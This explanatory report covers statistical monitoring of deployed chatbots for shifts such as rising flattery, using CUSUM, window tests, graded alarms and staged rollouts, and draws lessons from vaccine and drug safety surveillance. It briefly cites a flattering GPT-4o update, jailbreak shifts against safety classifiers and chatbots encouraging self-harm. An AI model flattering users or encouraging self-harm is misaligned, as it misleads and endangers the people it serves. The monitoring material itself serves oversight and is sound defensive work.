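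The company has to correct the comparison instead, either by monitoring topics separately or by comparing each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks. The second method needs 168 baselines, one for each hour of the week, and a month of data contains only about four examples of each. Holidays are also a problem. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found a surge in conversations about relationships on Valentine's Day, which an ordinary week wouldn't predict.

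Traffic also varies with the time of day. Students' use of Syntea, a study assistant described in *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026), peaked around 11 a.m. and was lowest between about 2 and 5 a.m. A detector that needs 290 answers will therefore take longer at night unless the company scores a larger share of the answers. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who run online services, suggests adding artificial requests or combining related services when traffic is low. Probes can serve as artificial requests for a chatbot, but the guide warns that successful artificial requests can hide a fault that affects only real users.

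### Setting the threshold from past data

When the theory doesn't fit the data, a company can run its detector on past streams in which nothing changed and raise the threshold until alarms are rare. A strict target is very hard to confirm this way. To be 95 percent confident that a detector raises no more than one false alarm a year, the company would need about three years of unchanged data without an alarm, and few models stay unchanged for that long. A target of one false alarm a week is much easier to check, since three weeks without an alarm are enough.

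In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested calibration of this kind on four classifiers that score prompts for harm. The main experiment covered all 800 combinations of the four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as known jailbreaks or reworded harmful requests. The detector used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. To set the threshold, Leong ran the detector on 50 unchanged streams, recorded the highest test statistic in each, and chose a threshold that about 3 percent of them exceeded.

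The detector raised an alarm in all 800 streams. Leong counted 694 of these alarms as valid and excluded the rest because they came before the shift or because the detector also raised an alarm on a matching stream without a shift. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with the shorter window and 45.6 with the longer one, which had slightly fewer false alarms. The delay also depended on the combination of classifier and shift. DeBERTa, a small classifier, took 23.5 prompts to detect known jailbreaks, while Llama Guard took 93.9 to detect harmful requests rewritten in Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English.

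The false alarm rates ranged from 2 to 9.5 percent per unchanged stream of 500 prompts. A service that scores 1,000 prompts a minute would have a false alarm every 5 to 25 minutes at those rates. The real rates could be higher, because some of the prompts used to measure false alarms were also used to set the threshold. The shifts were also easy to detect, since the stream switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones.

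Short windows can miss weaker shifts because they discard old evidence. In a simulation with DeBERTa's scores, the window of 100 detected a shift reliably only when it affected at least 20 percent of prompts. A CUSUM detected a shift affecting 4 percent, though it took about 930 prompts. When a shift affected 12 percent, the CUSUM always detected it, after 88 prompts on average, while the window detected it only 55 percent of the time and took 1,421 prompts. The two had similar but not identical false alarm rates, and both started exactly when the shift did, so these delays may not apply to a live monitor.

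Detectors also have to be calibrated on traffic similar to what they will monitor. When Leong replaced the harmless prompts with a mixture that included general chat, code and creative writing, the window detector's false alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. Recalibrating on the mixture brought it down to 2.6 percent. CUSUM raised false alarms on practically every stream in one run, but in another the mixture made almost no difference. Leong could not reconcile the two runs, so CUSUM's advantage on weak shifts still needs testing on realistic traffic.

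Leong also compared the window detector with a betting test. With the same 500 reference scores, the window detector took an average of 27.5 prompts to detect a shift, and the betting test took 35.7. The betting test had seemed better at catching weak shifts because it had 500 reference scores and the window detector had only 100. Some of the difference between published detectors may likewise come from how much baseline data each one had.

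### Early warning within one conversation

A single long conversation is much harder to monitor because it contains so little data. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had three models track budgets, inventories and similar records through 100-turn dialogues in which every turn had an exact answer. When the models were given the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60 percent to about 10 percent within twenty turns, even if the questions got no harder.

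Şenol applied five standard detectors, including CUSUM and EWMA, to accuracy and to other measures, such as how coherent the answers were. In some dialogues the questions became harder at a planned turn, and a detector had to raise an alarm within 33 turns to count as detecting the change. No measure qualified as an early warning, which also required raising an alarm before accuracy did in the same dialogue, keeping false alarms at the planned rate, and doing both across models.

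The measures often failed because they did not track accuracy. In one model, accuracy fell from 61 to 8 percent while the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model that has lost track of an inventory can consistently give the same wrong total. The accuracy collapse also began at the first turn, before a detector could learn what was normal. The main monitor needed 40 turns before it could raise any alarm, which was too late for changes planned at turn 34. A later version without this waiting period raised more alarms, but they were mostly late or did not carry over to the other models.

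Even a perfect measure would have had too little data. Şenol calculates the smallest drop in accuracy that a simple test can reliably detect:

smallest drop ≈ (1.64σ₀ + 0.84σ₁) / √n

Here n is the number of answers in the window, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer's correctness before and after the drop. The constants are set for a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at one check and an 80 percent chance of detection. With accuracy starting at 80 percent and a window of 20 turns, the smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points for one dialogue, 10 for six pooled dialogues and 5 for eighteen. In simulations of the actual detectors, which check repeatedly, a drop in a single dialogue had to be about 50 points to be detected.

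A company looking for a shift in its model should therefore pool the scores from many conversations. When Şenol pooled six dialogues, a CUSUM on accuracy detected all three kinds of planned change in both models used for validation. It also raised a false alarm in one of the four unchanged groups, but four groups are far too few to estimate the false alarm rate.

### Graded alarms

With a single threshold, the company must choose between waking an engineer too often and reacting too late. With several thresholds, it can respond to weak evidence with steps that take little effort and reserve more demanding steps for strong evidence.

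Google does this for faults such as failed requests. Each service has an error budget, the number of failures it is allowed in a month. The guide recommends alerting an engineer immediately if the service uses 2 percent of the budget in an hour or 5 percent in six hours. If it uses 10 percent in three days, an engineer can investigate on the next working day. Each alert also checks a shorter, more recent window, so it stops soon after the fault does.

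For a chatbot, an inexpensive response to an alarm is to score more answers. Suppose the company normally scores 10 a minute and sets its first threshold to allow about one false alarm a day. A rise in flattery from 5 to 15 percent would cross that threshold in about 14 minutes. The company then scores 1,000 new answers a minute for up to ten minutes, and calls people in only if the new answers raise the odds of a shift by a factor of 365. A real shift of this size would reach that level in about five seconds, while chance alone would reach it at most about once a year. Both steps together take less time than the 22 minutes that one strict detector would need at 10 answers a minute, and they require only about a sixtieth as much scoring as running at the higher rate all day.

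For small shifts, the first stage causes most of the delay. A rise from 5 to 6 percent would take about 16 hours to cross the first threshold, even with a detector tuned to a shift of that size, and a few more minutes to confirm.

Google advises against requiring a signal to persist for some time before raising any alarm, because a total failure would then have to last as long as a mild one to trigger an alert, and a fault that comes and goes might never trigger one. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested detectors of failures within a model's answer, requiring 1, 16 or 64 suspicious tokens in a row before an alarm. At the same rate of false alarms, requiring longer runs allowed a lower threshold, but the first alarm came no earlier. CUSUM handles persistence better because strong evidence crosses the threshold quickly and weak evidence can still add up.

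Human reviewers can then compare a sample of the new answers with older answers to similar requests. User reports can also trigger this review. For medical AI, Dolin and colleagues similarly propose testing first whether the data have changed, then whether performance has fallen by more than an acceptable margin, and finally which patients are affected. The later tests need correct diagnoses, which are scarce, so it makes sense to run them only when the first test finds a change.

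If the review confirms a harmful shift, the company can roll back to the previous version or, as Xie suggests, suspend only the affected feature. Easily reversible steps, such as OpenAI's edit to GPT-4o's system prompt, need less evidence.

For blatant shifts, a company could let software start the rollback. In our example, going from one false alarm a year to one a century adds only about 66 answers to the delay. But those rates include only false alarms caused by chance. A holiday could still trigger an automatic rollback based on last week's average, so it is safer to compare the new version with an old one that is answering requests at the same time.

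### Gradual rollout

A gradual rollout provides that comparison. The company gives the new version to a small, random share of users and increases the share in stages, while everyone else keeps using the old version.

The smaller share also produces less data. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers a minute and the company scores 1 percent of them. If 1 percent of users have the new version, the company scores only 10 of its answers each minute, and detecting the rise in flattery takes 29 minutes instead of 17 seconds. By then, the new version has given about 29,000 answers, about as many as it would have given in 17 seconds after a full release. A gradual rollout therefore doesn't reduce the number of answers people receive before the alarm unless the company changes how it samples answers.

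The monitor should instead score every answer from the new version. That requires no more scoring than before, and it cuts the delay back to 17 seconds and the number of answers to about 290. The monitor also has to record which version gave each answer, because in the combined stream the flattery rate would rise only from 5 to 5.1 percent, and detection would take about 32 hours.

Limiting a new version to 1 percent of users helps most after the alarm, because investigating a shift and undoing it can take a day, as it did for GPT-4o. If a chatbot gives 144 million answers a day, the new version would give all of them after a full release, but only about 1.4 million under the limit.

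The company can use a budget for harm to decide how quickly to expand the rollout. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) calculates how large each stage can be while keeping the chance of exhausting the budget below a set limit. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) uses a similar rule. Its example is a transport service that wants to avoid losing trips from more than 1,000 users. Expanding slowly delays improvements and safety fixes as well as faults.

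Some harms take longer to appear than any stage of a rollout lasts. If OpenAI had paused the release of the flattering GPT-4o at 1 percent of its weekly users, only about 5 million people would have had the new version, but OpenAI would also have received about a hundredth of the complaints. It might have needed to keep the rollout at 1 percent for longer than the three days it actually took to become convinced there was a problem.

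## How does drug safety monitoring find a new harm?

Drug safety monitoring finds new harms mainly through reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, and through health records, which researchers check to see whether people who took a drug fall ill more often than expected. Reports can reveal a harm that nobody thought to look for, but they can't show how common it is. Health records can show that, although researchers usually have to choose in advance which illnesses to watch.

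Drug safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance, is necessary because the trials before a product's release are too small to reveal rare reactions and often leave out frail people (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015, *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*). If a reaction affects 1 person in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting even one case.

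A "signal" in this field is evidence that a product may be causing harm and that someone should investigate. It is not proof.

### Why a count of reports can mislead

In the United States, reports of suspected harms from vaccines go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration run together. Manufacturers must pass on every report they receive, while doctors and families can choose whether to send one.

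A spontaneous report describes someone who took a product and became ill. It doesn't show how many people took the product and stayed well, so a hundred reports could mean a dangerous drug or a widely used one. Analysts can only roughly estimate the number of users from sales or prescriptions. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* compares reports with the number of patients who had prescriptions outside hospital. These figures omit hospital patients and over-the-counter drugs, and they include people who were prescribed a drug but never took it.

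Most reactions also go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94 percent, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent. Doctors report serious reactions somewhat more often, but in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median unreported share was still 85 percent. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada's reporting program received reports of only 4 percent of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years.

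The share of cases that doctors report varies widely, so analysts can't estimate the true number by multiplying the reports by a fixed factor. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020) estimates this share by dividing the rate of reports by the rate of illness in health records. VAERS received reports of 13 percent of the cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after ordinary flu vaccines, and 76 percent after the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine. Two vaccines that caused anaphylaxis equally often could therefore differ almost sixfold in how often it was reported.

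The reports that do arrive often lack details an investigator needs. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* found that reports in the Canadian and US databases contained about 30 percent of the possible information, compared with 40 percent in the British database and 51 percent in the Danish one.

### Comparing one drug's reports with all the others

Disproportionality analysis doesn't require knowing how many people took a drug. It uses only the reports, testing whether one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of the drug's reports. Suppose a database contains 100,000 reports, 1,000 of them about the drug.

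| | Reports naming the event | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 98,500 | 99,000 |

The event appears in 4 percent of the reports on this drug and in about 0.5 percent of the reports on others. The proportional reporting ratio divides one share by the other:

(40 / 1,000) / (500 / 99,000) ≈ 7.9

Analysts commonly call this a signal only if it meets three criteria. *Association of Guillain–Barré Syndrome With Nonavalent Human Papillomavirus Vaccine* (González Mariño, 2026) used a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, and 4 corresponds to roughly the 5 percent significance level. The table above gives a value of about 219, well above the threshold.

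The ratio does not measure risk. If the drug had the same 40 reports of the event but 4,000 reports in all, because it also caused many rashes, the ratio would fall to just under 2 and the signal would disappear. Another drug can also hide a signal. Suppose 400 of the 500 reports in the second row came from one older drug that is known to cause the event and has 2,000 reports in total. Leaving that drug out would raise the ratio from 7.9 to about 39.

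### Rare events and shrinkage

Small counts can produce large ratios by luck. If chance alone would produce 0.02 reports of an event for a new drug, a single report is 50 times the expected number. A database with thousands of drugs and events contains many such coincidences.

Bayesian methods deal with this by first assuming that a drug is probably ordinary, then revising that assumption gradually as data come in. A common measure, the information component, adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number and takes the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. This pulls the ratio toward 1, strongly when there are few reports and hardly at all when there are many. In the first table, 540 of all 100,000 reports name the event, so we expect 5.4 among the drug's 1,000. The table below compares that case with two rarer ones, before taking logarithms.

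| Observed reports | Expected reports | Plain ratio | Ratio after shrinkage | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 50 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 30 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 4.9 |

The single report ranks first by the plain ratio but last by the shrunken ratio. Analysts usually require the lower end of the interval to be above 1, which rules out the single report. Another method, the empirical Bayes geometric mean, is similar but estimates its starting assumption from all the drugs and events in the database.

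Researchers often calculate several of these measures. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* applied four of them to 21 years of VAERS reports on the syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Twenty-six vaccines passed all four thresholds. This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because all four measures are calculated from the same table. If doctors had reported the disorder more readily after vaccination because they had heard of a possible link, all four would be wrong.

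### Surges after publicity

Publicity can make people report harms they would otherwise have ignored or blamed on something else, an effect called stimulated reporting. If news coverage tripled every kind of report on the drug in our first example, its ratio would stay at 7.9. But coverage usually concerns a particular side effect. If only the reports of that side effect tripled, from 40 of 1,000 to 120 of 1,080, the ratio would rise to 22 even though the drug was no more dangerous.

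The French thyroid drug Levothyrox, which replaces a hormone that the thyroid gland fails to produce, shows how hard it can be to interpret such a surge. In March 2017 its manufacturer changed the inactive ingredients at the request of the French medicines agency, and in August the drug received heavy media coverage. Roche, Robert and Salam (2022), in *AI-based Approach for Safety Signals Detection from Social Networks*, write that many patients whose treatment had been stable suffered effects of fluctuating thyroid function.

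A slight difference in how much hormone patients absorbed could explain the complaints. So could the news coverage, because tiredness and similar symptoms are common, and someone who learns that a pill has changed may blame the pill for them. Each explanation could be true for some patients. A count of complaints can't separate the two explanations. Complaints from before the coverage would help more, as would blood tests of hormone levels before and after the switch.

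Roche and colleagues looked for earlier evidence on Doctissimo, a French health forum. They collected 110,260 comments by 7,650 people from 2000 to 2020 and trained a neural network to classify periods as normal or abnormal from pictures of the most frequent words in each period. The network reached 75 percent accuracy with a month of comments at a time and did worse with days or weeks. But the researchers already knew when the scandal had happened and studied only one drug, so the result doesn't show that a live monitor would have raised an alarm before the newspapers did. The forum's traffic also rose and fell over the years for unrelated reasons, which gave it its own denominator problem.

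### The rotavirus vaccine of 1998

One of the clearest successes of spontaneous reporting involved RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhea in infants. US regulators licensed it on August 31, 1998. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it, compared with 1 of 4,633 in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the label still mentioned the condition, and health officials asked doctors to report any cases.

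VAERS received ten reports of intussusception in infants given the rotavirus vaccine between December 18, 1998 and June 2, 1999, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. In the preceding eight years, it had received four reports of intussusception after all other vaccines. Most of the infants given the rotavirus vaccine had fallen ill after their first dose and within a week of a dose. CDC took this timing as a sign that the vaccine might be the cause and began two large studies.

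By July 7 there were 15 reports, still not an unusual number. According to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, infants had received about 1.5 million doses by June 1, and before the vaccine existed, about 51 infants in 100,000 were hospitalized with intussusception each year. At that rate, chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases in the week after a dose. VAERS had reports of only 11 such cases among infants vaccinated before June.

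The 11 reports were fewer than expected, but CDC knew that doctors report only some cases. If they had reported about half, as researchers later estimated, there would have been about 23 cases. The timing was also suspicious. It wasn't conclusive, because doctors are more likely to suspect a vaccine when the illness follows within days.

CDC then looked at two other sources. In records from Kaiser Permanente, a health care organization in Northern California, the age-adjusted rate of intussusception was 5.7 times as high as normal in the week after vaccination. That figure was based on a single case, and its confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota had five cases among vaccinated infants, all within two weeks of a dose. None of the three sources was conclusive, but all suggested a higher risk after vaccination.

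On July 16, 1999, ten and a half months after licensing, CDC recommended postponing the vaccine until November. Waiting would do little harm, because the rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country and better data would arrive before then. The studies found that vaccinated infants were 30 to 37 times as likely as others to develop intussusception three to seven days after the first dose. CDC's vaccine advisers voted on October 22 to stop recommending RotaShield, and the manufacturer withdrew it that month, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*.

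By the end of the year, VAERS had 112 reports of cases that began before August 15, up from 15 in early July. CDC gives no reason for the jump, but publicity probably brought in many older cases, since CDC had publicly asked for reports and infants had stopped receiving the vaccine. Medical records confirmed 95 of the 112 cases, so complaints that surge after news coverage can still be accurate.

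### Checking health records every week

More than 500,000 infants had received RotaShield before its withdrawal, and US health agencies wanted to detect such problems sooner. They already had a suitable source of data in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the CDC and four health maintenance organizations founded in 1990 (Davis, 2013, *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*). The Datalink links people's vaccinations to their later diagnoses, and it grew to cover more than nine million people.

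Since 2005 the Datalink has used these records for active surveillance of new vaccines. For each vaccine, researchers choose a few illnesses to watch, based on trials, early VAERS reports or published concerns. They also choose a risk window, such as the 42 days after a dose. Each organization keeps its patients' records and sends only weekly totals, such as how many people of a certain age had the vaccine and how many of them then had a seizure.

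The number of vaccinated people and the usual rate of the illness determine the expected number of cases, μ, and the records show the observed number, c. Unlike spontaneous reports, the Datalink shows how many people were vaccinated and includes cases whether or not anyone suspects the vaccine.

### The maximized sequential probability ratio test

The Datalink's researchers first used a sequential probability ratio test, which adds up evidence much as CUSUM does. They had to choose in advance how large an increase in risk to test for, and, as with CUSUM, a poor choice could hide a real change. Davis gives the example of a vaccine that raises the risk by 20 percent. Testing for a 20 percent increase would eventually produce a signal, but testing for a doubling would produce evidence that the vaccine was safe.

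The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff and colleagues solved the problem with the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. It is a simple form of the generalized likelihood ratio, so it uses whichever increase in risk fits the data best. Kulldorff and Silva assume that the number of cases follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. If the vaccine multiplies the risk by R, the likelihood ratio is

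e^((1 − R)μ) × R^c

This is largest when R equals c/μ, the observed number divided by the expected number. Substituting that value and taking the logarithm gives the test statistic:

(μ − c) + c ln(c/μ)

The statistic is zero when c is no larger than μ, because the test looks only for increases. MaxSPRT always counts from the beginning instead of searching for a change point, because a vaccine that causes seizures has caused them since the first dose.

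The researchers must also decide when monitoring will end. They express this limit, T, as an expected number of cases instead of a date, so that a vaccine with few users gets a longer period. Suppose T is 20. For a total false alarm probability of 5 percent, the threshold is then 3.63. If the researchers expected 5 seizures by now and observed 12, the statistic is

(5 − 12) + 12 ln(12/5) ≈ 3.51

That isn't quite enough for a signal, but a thirteenth seizure would bring it to 4.42 and produce one. If the count never reaches the threshold before the expected number of cases reaches 20, monitoring ends without a signal.

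Longer monitoring needs only a slightly higher threshold, 4.32 for a T of 1,000, and greatly improves the chance of finding modest risks. The test detects a 50 percent increase in risk 45 percent of the time with a T of 20 and 98 percent of the time with a T of 100. Kulldorff and Silva argue that safety monitors should generally accept the longer period, because a few more months of analysis cost little once the system is running.

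### Waiting for more than one case

At the start, when almost no cases are expected, a single case can produce a signal. In the example above, this happens if the first seizure comes before the expected number reaches about 0.01. Few health officials would want to question a vaccine because of one seizure, so researchers sometimes require a minimum number of cases for a signal.

This does not necessarily slow detection, because it also allows a lower threshold. The test can no longer raise the earliest false alarms, so it can be more sensitive later. The next table gives Kulldorff and Silva's results for a T of 20. They measure delay as the number of cases that would normally have occurred before the signal.

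| Minimum cases | Threshold | Chance of detecting a doubled risk | Average delay, doubled risk | Average delay, tenfold risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.63 | 92.1% | 6.96 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 3.29 | 93.6% | 6.62 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 94.8% | 6.57 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 95.7% | 6.96 | 1.00 |

With a minimum of three cases, the twelve seizures in the example would have been enough. But a minimum delays the detection of harm from the most dangerous products. If one case a month is normal, requiring ten cases delays the discovery of a tenfold risk from about 8 days to a month. Kulldorff and Silva suggest a minimum of three to six cases.

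The real delays are longer, because nobody knows how many people will fall ill within 42 days of a dose until the 42 days are over. Records can also arrive late. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) reports that some Datalink studies waited 12 weeks for nearly complete data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers avoided the wait by estimating how many cases were still missing. Late corrections can also undermine the threshold, because most sequential tests assume that data from earlier analyses will never change (*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*).

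### A limit on false alarms for a fixed period

MaxSPRT limits the chance of any false signal from the first dose to the planned end of monitoring, usually to 5 percent, instead of guaranteeing a minimum average run length. This limit suits a new vaccine because officials are checking whether it causes one particular illness and may withdraw it after a signal.

The same design makes MaxSPRT slow to detect a harm that begins later, such as one caused by a manufacturing fault. Suppose T is 100 and a vaccine doubles the risk from the start. If the counts follow their averages, the signal comes when about 10 cases would have been expected without the added risk. If the vaccine starts doubling the risk only after 50 cases have been expected and observed, the signal takes about 26 more expected cases. The delay is longer because the data from the safe period dilute the evidence. CUSUM avoids this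 because its score keeps returning to zero while the vaccine is harmless.

The 5 percent limit also depends on an accurate background rate, because the test can't distinguish a dangerous vaccine from an underestimate of that rate. Kulldorff and Silva found that if the true rate were 50 percent higher than assumed, a harmless vaccine would have a 45 percent chance of a false signal with a T of 20 and a 98 percent chance with a T of 100. Longer monitoring therefore makes this kind of error more likely to cause a false signal, even though it makes chance errors easier to control.

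### Seizures after a combined vaccine

In 2005 US regulators licensed MMRV, a single injection that protects toddlers against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox). Until then, children had received one injection for the first three diseases and another for chickenpox. CDC's advisers initially preferred the combined vaccine.

The Datalink began monitoring the combined vaccine weekly in 2007 for six outcomes, including seizures. A signal for seizures appeared after about 43,000 doses, which children had received between February 2006 and August 2007. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* reports that the researchers presented their findings to CDC's advisers in February 2008. The committee, which met on February 27 according to CDC's *Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP)* (2008), dropped its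 preference for the combined vaccine.

Monitoring continued until October 2008, by which time 83,107 children had received MMRV. Their risk of a seizure 7 to 10 days later was 1.98 times that of children who had received the two injections on the same day (confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). The combined vaccine caused about one additional febrile seizure (a seizure brought on by fever) for every 2,300 doses.

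At that rate, the 43,000 doses before the signal would have caused only about 18 additional seizures, which spontaneous reports would probably not have revealed. Fevers and seizures were already known effects of measles vaccines, so a doctor who saw one case had no reason to suspect the combination vaccine. Detecting the harm required comparing two seizure rates, which VAERS can't measure.

### Signals that turned out to be false

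Most of the signals from the Datalink's first years of active surveillance were false. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports that three years of monitoring five vaccines, each for five to seven outcomes, produced ten signals. One of them, the seizures after MMRV, led to a change in national policy. The researchers investigated the other nine and found them spurious.

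With 25 to 35 combinations of vaccine and outcome, and a 5 percent limit on the probability of a false signal for each, we would expect chance to produce fewer than two false signals. Yih and colleagues attributed false signals to chance, but also to imprecise background rates, unsuitable comparison groups, wrong diagnosis codes and changes over time in how doctors recorded illnesses.

Davis gives an example from the Datalink's early trials on old data. Researchers had expected a newer whooping cough vaccine to cause fewer seizures than the one it replaced, but at first it appeared to cause more. The health plans had become better at collecting data, so they recorded more seizures in the later years, when children were receiving the newer vaccine. After the researchers adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine was safer.

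Comparison with past rates seems especially prone to such errors. OHDSI's *Vaccine Surveillance Method in Observational Data* summarizes a test of this approach that Xintong Li and colleagues ran on four databases. They used 93 negative controls, which are illnesses that the vaccines almost certainly don't cause. The usual method of comparison often found increased risks anyway, overestimating some by as much as 100 percent. One reason is that vaccinated people tend to be older and sicker than the general population.

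Adjusting for age and sex helped, and calibration helped more. In calibration, analysts measure how large an increase the method typically finds for the negative controls, and require a larger one before they believe a new result. But calibration also made the method miss more of the real harms.

### What two sources add to each other

Reports and health records have complementary weaknesses, so investigators can quickly check a signal from one in the other. Menactra, a meningitis vaccine for adolescents, was licensed in 2005. Soon after its introduction, VAERS received several reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, the nerve disorder mentioned earlier. The Datalink was already monitoring the vaccine and had found no increase in the disorder. Davis writes that this reassured the health agencies, and vaccination continued. But the disorder is very rare and the number of vaccinated people was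 still small, so a firm answer on safety required a much larger study.

Researchers can also match individual cases across sources. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) matched VAERS reports on RotaShield with cases from CDC's two studies, using details such as birth date, state and date of vaccination. The three sources contained 84 different cases, with 35 matches. The researchers then used capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If half of the cases in a study also appear among the reports, doctors have probably reported about half of all cases, counting those nobody has found.

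This method estimated that VAERS had received 47 percent of the cases. After correction, the data showed a risk 22.7 times normal three to seven days after vaccination, similar to the results of the full studies. The method assumes that a case in one source is no more likely than other cases to appear in another. If severe cases were more likely to appear in both, the true share would be lower than 47 percent. The researchers suggest that linking sources could speed up safety assessments, but they did this work after the withdrawal and didn't measure any time saved.

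Anyone who combines sources must decide how much they need to agree. Requiring a signal in both sources would have prevented a false alarm about Menactra. It would also have delayed action on RotaShield, because the Kaiser data were not statistically significant in July 1999, and it would probably have missed the seizures after MMRV.

There is less evidence for ordinary drugs than for vaccines. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test of MaxSPRT on six years of records from about eight million people. MaxSPRT detected the known harms of four of five drugs and raised no signal for two negative-control drugs. But when Gandhi and colleagues searched for recent studies that used such rapid analysis, all 18 they found were on vaccines. They explain that a vaccine is a brief exposure whose effects usually appear within a known window, and that millions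 of people may receive it within months. A patient may take a drug for years before it causes harm, and by then the illness has many other possible causes.

### From a signal to a decision

Because most signals are false, investigators check them before changing policy. Yih and colleagues call three tools indispensable: analyzing when the cases occurred, adjusting for differences between patients, and reviewing the medical charts. The investigation of MMRV used all three.

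The researchers first checked when the seizures occurred, using a program that compared every possible window of 1 to 21 days after vaccination and corrected for having tried hundreds of them. Seizures clustered 8 to 10 days after MMRV, which fits the known timing of fevers after measles vaccines. If the signal had come from a change in record-keeping, the extra seizures should have been spread over the whole period.

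Reviewers then read the charts without knowing which vaccine each child had received. Of 491 apparent seizures after either MMRV or the separate injections, 451 had usable records, and 87 percent of those were febrile seizures. The share of confirmed cases was about the same in both groups, so wrong codes couldn't explain the difference.

Finally, the researchers changed the comparison, because the signal had come from comparing seizure rates after MMRV with rates in earlier years, the method that caused so many false alarms elsewhere. They repeated the analysis using only recent years. They then compared the days of highest risk with later days for the same children, so lasting differences between families or hospitals couldn't affect the result. Both analyses confirmed that seizure rates were about two or more times as high.

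Only 6 of the 18 studies that Gandhi and colleagues reviewed followed their rapid analysis with a more rigorous one. This second analysis can matter even when the first signal is strong. Early monitoring of the shingles vaccine Shingrix suggested a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, but the increase did not last as more data arrived.

How much proof officials need depends on what they plan to do. CDC suspended RotaShield before its studies were complete because a pause in summer would do little harm and was easy to reverse. After the MMRV signal, its advisers only stopped preferring the combined vaccine to separate injections, since the separate injections protected children against the same diseases. The balance of benefit and harm can also differ between countries. In the United States, rotavirus killed 20 to 40 children a year, and most severe cases were treatable with fluids. Worldwide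 it killed about 600,000, so a vaccine that harmed one infant in 10,000 could still have saved many lives elsewhere.

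## How can user reports and automated monitoring be combined?

User reports are most useful for showing which behaviors to measure, and automated scores are better for deciding whether those behaviors have changed. A company can turn a cluster of complaints into a new question for its judge model, then look for a shift in the judge's scores instead of in the number of complaints. No published study seems to have tested this on a deployed chatbot, so the case for it rests on statistics, drug safety, and experiments that used reports alone.

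### What carries over from drugs to models

Counts of harm from AI, like counts of drug reactions, depend on how much people use a product and how readily they report problems, as well as on how often it causes harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), who make this point about AI in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched a public database of news stories for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The rise could have come from chatbots becoming more dangerous, more people using them or the press covering more cases.

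The company that runs a chatbot knows how many conversations it has handled, so it can calculate complaints per million conversations for each topic and model version. This rate adjusts for changes in usage, but it may still shift if people become more or less willing to report problems. Outsiders rarely have the conversation counts. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop therefore argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) that governments should collect usage data and link it to incident reports.

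A company can also investigate a complaint by sending the stored messages from that conversation to the old and new versions of the model many times and comparing the answers. This works best when the weights or the system prompt have changed. An intermittent fault in the serving systems, such as the compiler error that affected Claude, may not reappear.

Engineers also need enough detail in a user's report to replay the problem. In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers said they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and the product the user reached it through. Most of the 12 reporting systems in the study ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. A feedback button inside the chatbot could attach these details automatically.

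A company can often withdraw a bad update within about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so it can act on weaker evidence than it would need for a permanent decision.

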